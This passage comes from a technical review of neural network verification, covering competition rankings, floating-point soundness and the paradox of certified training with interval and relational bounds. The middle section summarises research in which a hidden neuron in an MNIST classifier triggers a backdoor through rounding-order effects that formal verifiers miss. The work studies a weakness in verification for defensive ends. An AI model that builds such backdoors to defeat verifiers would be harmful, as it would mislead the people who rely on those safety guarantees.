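| 2 | Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, an exact solver, case splitting |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes, case splitting |
| 5 | NNV | star sets |
| 6 | CORA | zonotopes, case splitting |
| 9 | SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN, no splitting |
| 11 | nnenum | star sets |
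| 13 | Agate | IBP, input splitting |

The three leading tools all use relational domains, and Agate, the only tool that relied on plain IBP for its proofs, came last. Its ranking is weak evidence against IBP, because Agate was an early, unfinished implementation by a single developer. It entered 17 of the 30 benchmarks, and a late bug made it submit invalid counterexamples.

NNV and nnenum also finished far apart, in fifth and eleventh place respectively, although both use the star set domain. NNV entered many more benchmarks than nnenum, which ran only on a CPU. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that cannot split cases, finished ahead of nnenum, which is complete for ReLU networks.

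The scoring also makes it harder to compare domains. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080. A counterexample earns as many points as a proof, although finding one depends on the attack and not on the bounds. A tool's rank therefore reflects its attacks, splitting rules, hardware, supported layers and tuning as well as its domain.

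The competition's new specification language can express properties that link several networks or several runs of one network. The PyRAT team says its relational zonotopes make these properties manageable, so we may yet learn more about domains from competition results on them.

### What a controlled comparison would need

SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, could be a good starting point for a comparison. Replacing only CROWN and α-CROWN with IBP would show how much linear bounds add across all the competition's benchmarks. Zonotopes could be tested the same way.

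A comparison would need the same architecture trained both in the ordinary way and with IBP at several radii, because the gain depends on the training. It would also need to report the share of inputs certified as well as the widths of the bounds, since a bound can become 100 times narrower without certifying any more inputs. Attacks or an exact solver would show how many of the remaining inputs any method could still certify.

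Each method should also get the same total time. IBP could then use the time it saves to split the input, as Agate does, and the relational methods could split cases. None of the three studies above combines an IBP baseline, networks trained with and without IBP, certified shares and running times.

### Rounding affects every method

In 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP noticed that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. They computed the results with and without a small tolerance, and only the fifth and sixth places changed. The 2026 rules specify which software checks counterexamples and require the input to meet the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise tools that claim a proof.

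*No Soundness in the Real World* explains why such disagreements matter outside a competition. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the network's exact real-valued output, and *practically sound* if they contain whatever the deployed computer returns. These requirements differ because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. The order varies between software libraries and graphics processors, and it can change from one run to the next.

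Adding 512 ones, then a large number ω, then −ω gives 512, and every step in this order is exact. Interval arithmetic that follows the same order and rounds outwards gives [512, 512], which is sound for the real-valued sum. But if the deployed computation starts with ω, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which is outside those bounds.

Relational methods don't help with this sum. Their advantage comes from cancelling uncertain quantities that appear more than once, and here every term is a known constant. DeepPoly and CROWN end up with the sum itself, which they must still evaluate with interval arithmetic in some order. A zonotope has no input symbols to cancel either. The implementations of DeepZ add a little width to allow for rounding, which may happen to cover the other result but isn't guaranteed to.

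The paper uses such sums to build attacks. A hidden "detector" neuron in an MNIST classifier computes one of these sums and activates a backdoor when the result indicates a particular precision or order of addition. The network's accuracy is 98.11% with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active. The table shows whether four of the tested verifiers found the backdoor when running in 64-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor. The detectors get harder to find from order 1 to order 3.

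| Verifier | Precision | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify (IBP and an exact solver) | missed | noticed | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN | missed | noticed | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly | missed | noticed | noticed | missed |
| DeepZ | missed | noticed | noticed | missed |

Every tested verifier missed the precision and order 3 backdoors. The networks are artificial, and the order 3 backdoor never activated in the eight software and hardware settings tested. The results prove that an attacker could exploit a gap in the guarantee, but they don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof for a normally trained network. Careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't close the gap, because the guarantee still covers only the real-valued network. This applies both to the method by Krukowski and colleagues, who control every rounding error in their own calculation and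 describe this as a first, and to DeepZ, which had done so in 2018.

If the deployed computer always adds in the same known order, a verifier can run interval arithmetic with the same order, precision and rounding, and its bounds will contain the deployed output. This works well for IBP because its lower and upper bounds can follow the network's sums term by term. Back-substitution multiplies the weights of different layers together, so it computes sums that the deployed network never performs and would need a separate allowance for the network's rounding.

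## Whether tighter bounds train better networks

Networks trained on IBP's loose bounds often end up with the highest certified robustness, even though relational bounds are tighter. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training. It is surprising because a tighter bound gives a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss, and because relational bounds certify more images than IBP on an ordinarily trained network.

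### The paradox on one network

They demonstrate it on a three-layer convolutional classifier for MNIST digits. To measure tightness, they trained the network in the ordinary way and recorded the percentage of test images that each relaxation certified at 100 perturbation radii between 0 and 0.07. The tightness score is the area under the curve of that percentage against radius, so a method that certified every image at every radius would score 7. They then trained the same architecture with each relaxation and certified each trained network with the same relaxation at ε = 0.3.

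| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox resets every unstable ReLU to an interval, as ReluVal does. The "(R)" marks training that uses the CROWN-IBP bound throughout, unlike the better-known hybrid that gradually shifts to IBP.

IBP also came first in four of the other five combinations of dataset and network. The exception was a fully connected network for pictures of clothing, where CROWN-IBP (R) certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%. That difference is smaller than the usual variation between IBP runs with different random seeds.

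The paradox depends strongly on the size of the perturbation, as the full MNIST results show.

| Network | ε | IBP | DeepZ | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 89.5% | 92.5% | 91.6% |
| Fully connected | 0.2 | 82.4% | 85.1% | 80.6% |
| Fully connected | 0.3 | 74.0% | 64.2% | 57.3% |
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 94.6% | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 91.3% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
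| Convolutional | 0.3 | 86.8% | 69.8% | 70.2% |

DeepZ beats IBP on both networks at ε = 0.1. Any explanation of the paradox must therefore account for why it appears mainly at large radii.

### What a perfect optimiser would do

Jovanović and colleagues prove that a strictly tighter relaxation does at least as well as a looser one if training finds the best possible weights. The tighter relaxation certifies at least as many images at the weights that are best for the looser one, and it must do at least as well as that with its own best weights.

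The theorem has a narrow scope. Among these relaxations, only hBox is known to be strictly tighter than IBP. DeepZ and CROWN usually give tighter bounds but, as shown earlier, not always. The theorem also concerns the number of certified images, while training minimises a cross-entropy loss on images outside the test set.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how far training fell short of what each relaxation could certify. Jovanović and colleagues certified each trained network with all five relaxations. The last column below gives the highest share that each relaxation certified on any of the convolutional networks trained for ε = 0.3, including one trained with the hybrid. (The paper's column headings for DeepZ and CROWN appear to be swapped, and the table corrects for this.)

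| Relaxation used to certify | Network trained with the same relaxation | Best network found |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| hBox | 83.7% | 86.8%, trained with IBP |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 75.4% | 78.0%, trained with the hybrid |
| CROWN | 70.2% | 74.0%, trained with DeepZ |
| DeepZ | 69.8% | 69.8% |

For hBox, CROWN-IBP (R) and CROWN, training missed better weights that existed. For hBox, this accounts for the whole gap to IBP. But the best network found for CROWN is still 12.8 percentage points below IBP's result, and no better network was found for DeepZ. The IBP-trained network doesn't close the gap for either method, because CROWN certifies only 46.7% of images on it and DeepZ only 12.4%. These results show that optimisation fails, but not that this failure explains most of the gap for the tightest relaxations.

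### Jumps in the loss

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and relies on the loss changing gradually too. Some relaxations break this assumption. Consider the network

ReLU(x + w) + 1

with x in [−1, 1] and a single adjustable weight w. For any w up to 1, the true minimum of the output is 1, and IBP finds it exactly.

CROWN chooses the lower line for an unstable ReLU by comparing the two ends of its input range, here [w − 1, w + 1]. If w is between −1 and 0, it chooses the line 0, and the lower bound is 1. If w is between 0 and 1, it chooses the line x + w, and the lower bound is w. The bound therefore jumps from 1 down to 0 as w increases past 0. The gradient is 0 just to the left of the jump and 1 just to the right, so it does not reflect the drop.

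hBox jumps when a ReLU becomes stable. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w) and the output subtracts one from the other, so it is always 0. While w is below 1, both ReLUs are unstable, and hBox treats them as unrelated values in [0, 1 + w]. Its lower bound, −1 − w, falls towards −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both ReLUs become stable, hBox recognises that they are equal, and the bound jumps to 0.

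IBP and DeepZ have no jumps. In DeepZ, the slope λ = u/(u − l) approaches 1 as l approaches 0 and approaches 0 as u approaches 0, so the parallelogram shrinks smoothly to the exact line as the ReLU becomes stable.

Jovanović and colleagues took a five-layer MNIST network with ordinary training, shifted the first layer's weights along the gradient, and plotted the resulting bounds. The bounds from IBP and DeepZ did not jump, but those from hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) did, with CROWN's jumping most often. During certified training, hBox's jumps were common at first and became rarer as the ReLUs stabilised, while CROWN's became more common because a larger share of its ReLUs stayed unstable.

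### Sensitivity to the weights

DeepZ's loss is continuous, yet DeepZ did worst on the convolutional network. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to *sensitivity*, which measures how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. If training shifts the first layer's weights by an amount δ in a fixed direction, IBP's output bounds are piecewise linear in δ, because its later steps only add bounds, multiply them by fixed weights and clip them at 0.

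DeepZ and CROWN also divide. For the neuron ReLU((1 + δ)x + 0.5), with x in [−1, 1] and small δ, the input range is [−0.5 − δ, 1.5 + δ]. IBP's upper bound is 1.5 + δ. The constant in DeepZ's upper line is

(1.5 + δ)(0.5 + δ) / (2 + 2δ)

which is a ratio of polynomials. The next layer adds many such ratios with different denominators, and each new ReLU layer divides again. The paper calculates an upper limit on the degree of the polynomials. For the five-layer network, whose widest layer has 400 neurons, it exceeds a trillion. Functions of this kind can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

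The limit is a worst case and doesn't measure how many local optima a real network has. In the paper's illustration, gradient descent on a DeepZ bound stops at a poor local optimum while IBP reaches a better value, even though DeepZ is tighter at every point along the way. Jovanović and colleagues chose this network from several random ones because it showed the effect best, so the example shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

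Sensitivity may partly explain why the paradox depends on the radius ε. A larger ε makes more ReLUs unstable, and only unstable ReLUs introduce the division.

### Changing one property at a time

The clearest evidence that jumps in the bounds do harm comes from deliberately loosened versions of IBP. In one version, Jovanović and colleagues widened the interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount ω at both ends, which keeps the bounds continuous. In the others, the widening followed a sawtooth pattern between 0 and ω. These bounds are tighter than the continuous ones but have jumps, and a parameter F controls the number of jumps. The table shows the average share of MNIST images certified at ε = 0.3 over four runs.

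| Version | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 82.0% | 80.0% | 73.4% |
| Few jumps (F = 1) | 83.1% | 81.8% | 78.3% |
| Many jumps (F = 100) | 82.0% | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| Very many jumps (F = 1,000) | 81.9% | 57.0% | 11.3% |

The tighter bounds trained better networks when there were few jumps, so tightness does help when little else changes. With very many jumps, training collapsed at ω = 2, and the 11.3% accuracy is about what a network gets by always predicting the same digit.

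The real relaxations were harder to repair. Jovanović and colleagues made variants of hBox, DeepZ and CROWN by systematically changing their lower and upper lines. Removing the jumps or the division usually loosened the bounds or introduced new jumps, and no variant outperformed IBP.

They also repeated the main MNIST experiment with different initial weights, regularisation, learning rates and optimisers. On the convolutional network, hBox's result varied between 69.0% and 85.9%. At half the usual learning rate it nearly matched IBP, which certified 86.6%. CROWN and DeepZ stayed between 66% and 71% in all these settings. If these two methods also have an optimisation problem, ordinary tuning doesn't solve it.

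### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, try to remove the obstacle without changing the relaxation. They replace the loss at the current weights with its average over randomly perturbed copies of the weights:

smoothed loss at θ = average of L(θ + e)

where each entry of e comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In the one-weight example, CROWN's lower bound drops from 1 to 0 at w = 0. With σ = 0.1, the averaged bound at that point is about 0.54, and it changes gradually on both sides. Balauca and colleagues prove that smoothing makes the loss continuous and differentiable under mild conditions, and that it makes local minima shallower. The amount matters. On a small convolutional network, σ = 0.000001 left an unwanted local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005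 made the loss almost flat.

Calculating the average exactly would take too much computation, so they estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE perturbs the weights by e and by −e, compares the two losses, and moves the weights along e in proportion to the difference. It repeats this for many random directions. Because PGPE needs only the values of the loss, it accounts for jumps in the loss and works even with bounds that have no usable gradient. But with 256 perturbed copies it tests only 128 directions at a time, and some runs took more than a week on eight graphics processors.

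The other estimate, RGS, averages the ordinary gradients at two perturbed copies. It is up to 40 times faster, but it doesn't account for the jumps. At w = 0 in the example, the gradients to the left and right are 0 and 1, so the estimate is positive on average, even though the smoothed bound is falling steeply. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS doesn't reliably recover the gradient of the smoothed loss when the original has jumps.

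They first tested PGPE on a three-layer convolutional network with several thousand weights. DeepPoly, which uses the same ReLU bounds as CROWN, was the tightest relaxation in this comparison. They certified every network with MN-BaB, a complete verifier, so no training method benefited from being certified with its own bounds.

| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | DeepPoly, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
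|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

IBP wins every row with ordinary gradients, but DeepPoly wins every row with PGPE. The reversal is partly due to IBP getting 3 to 4 points worse in each case, because PGPE is a weaker optimiser for a loss that was already easy to optimise. In the more demanding comparison with IBP trained by ordinary gradients, DeepPoly with PGPE wins at the two small radii and loses at the two large ones.

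The largest improvement came on a network with about 1,100 weights, on MNIST at ε = 0.1. PGPE raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 68.47% to 85.00%, compared with 82.46% for IBP. Training on α-CROWN's even tighter bounds gave 85.15%. On a network this small, poor optimisation had clearly limited the accuracy of training with DeepPoly's tight relaxation.

RGS made it possible to train a five-layer network. The table gives certified accuracies, with the IBP-based method MTL-IBP for comparison.

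| Dataset and ε | IBP | MTL-IBP | DeepPoly | DeepPoly, RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 96.25% | 95.95% | 97.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 87.71% | 88.68% | – | 87.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.12% | 29.62% | – | 25.25% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, DeepPoly beats IBP by 7.8 points without smoothing, and smoothing adds another 1.75. So at this radius, the paradox had already disappeared on the larger network before smoothing. MTL-IBP gets most of this benefit with far less computation than DeepPoly. At the large radii, DeepPoly still does worse than plain IBP, even with smoothing.

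Balauca and colleagues speculate that large perturbations require IBP's strong regularisation, the pressure it puts on the weights beyond what is needed to fit the data. Large perturbations make many more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron makes certification much harder. On this view, IBP's looseness is useful because it penalises networks that would be hard to certify.

They also applied smoothed DeepPoly training to a network already trained with IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy was 29.25%, compared with 25.25% from the usual start. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it was 88.69%, level with MTL-IBP. The starting weights matter a great deal, but the experiment lacks a control in which IBP training continues for the same extra time.

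### Training until the loss is a proof

Tight bounds have a different role when the training loss is itself the proof. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, train networks with zonotopes to prove that a moving system, such as a robot, never enters an unsafe state. The network acts as a *barrier certificate*, a function B that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

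- B is positive on every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative on every initial state.
- Wherever B is zero, the system's motion makes B decrease.

A system that starts where B is zero or negative can then never cross into the positive region. Earlier methods train a network on sample states, try to verify it, and train again if verification fails. Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead pass whole sets of states through the network as zonotopes and penalise any bound that leaves a condition unproved. For the unsafe states, the penalty is

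max(0, small margin − lower bound on B)

The other two conditions have similar penalties. Because the bounds are sound, a total loss of zero proves that the system is safe without separate verification.

The last condition is the hardest because the states where B is zero change at every training step. The method repeatedly splits the state space and discards parts where the bounds show that B cannot be zero. It then checks the direction of motion on the remaining zonotopes.

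Relational bounds work in training here, but this result is little evidence for or against the paradox. Unlike an image classifier, which has to generalise to new images, a barrier certificate only has to satisfy its conditions on one known state space. Splitting that space also keeps the sets small, and the paradox is weakest for small sets.

### Where certified training stands

The certified accuracies that Jovanović and colleagues reported are now mainly of historical interest. Their best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 was 30.3%, from the CROWN-IBP hybrid on a four-layer network. Researchers now usually compare methods on a seven-layer network with about 17 million weights, which is too large for DeepPoly training even with RGS. The leading methods on that network all use IBP bounds.

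CTBench, a benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, retrained these methods under common conditions and tuned each with a grid search. Balauca and colleagues quote the following results for the seven-layer network.

| Dataset and ε | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 63.24% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% | 19.82% |
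| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% |

Smoothed DeepPoly training reached 59.34% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a wide five-layer network of 1.25 million weights, while MTL-IBP reached 56.36% on the same network. Tight bounds therefore give the better result at equal size, but IBP needs less computation, which allows a larger network that does better still. At 8/255, CTBench found that MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was only 0.13 points higher than well-tuned IBP's.

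According to Kaulen and colleagues, CTBench's tuning often favoured certified accuracy over clean accuracy. Their own 2026 search, described earlier, looks for the best combinations of the two. It covers IBP, the CROWN-IBP hybrid, SABR and MTL-IBP, with three runs of 100 trials each. They then check the most promising networks with the complete verifier α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

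At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the search was limited to networks with at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy. SABR and MTL-IBP supplied all the best combinations of the two, and SABR improved on earlier results by more than one point in both. The older CROWN-IBP hybrid gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy over its best published result. At 8/255, where the minimums were 40% and 25%, all four methods supplied some of the best combinations. IBP and CROWN-IBP did best when clean accuracy had priority, and SABR and MTL-IBP did best when the priority was certified accuracy. The differences were modest, so Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

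The CROWN-IBP hybrid has a setting that determines how much of the tighter bound remains in the loss at the end of training. In their search on CIFAR-10, higher values worked better at a radius of 2/255, but values near zero, which leave almost pure IBP, were essential at 8/255. The smaller networks showed the same pattern, with tighter bounds helping at small radii and IBP working better at large ones.

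Even the best of these figures are probably too high. Researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did so in their main study to keep the results comparable. When they tuned on separate validation images instead, the results were always worse. Setting aside a fifth of the training images for validation may account for some of the drop.

### An experiment that could settle the question

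Two explanations remain for IBP's advantage at large radii. Tight relaxations may have better solutions that gradient descent fails to find, or minimising their losses may lead to networks with too many unstable neurons to certify. Certified accuracy on test images can't distinguish between these explanations, because it would be low under either one.

Researchers could test whether optimisation is at fault by comparing losses on the training images. They would train the same five-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with IBP, DeepPoly and smoothed DeepPoly, using several random seeds for each, and then compute the DeepPoly loss of every finished network. If an IBP-trained network has a lower DeepPoly loss than the networks trained to minimise that loss, optimisation has failed, and better smoothing or better starting weights should help.

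If the DeepPoly-trained networks have the lower DeepPoly loss but a complete verifier certifies fewer test images on them, the problem is the loss rather than the optimisation. Counting unstable neurons would then test whether DeepPoly training lacks regularisation. If it does, adding a penalty on unstable neurons should close the gap. Networks that start from IBP weights would need a control group that continues with IBP for the same number of steps, to rule out longer training as the cause of any gain.
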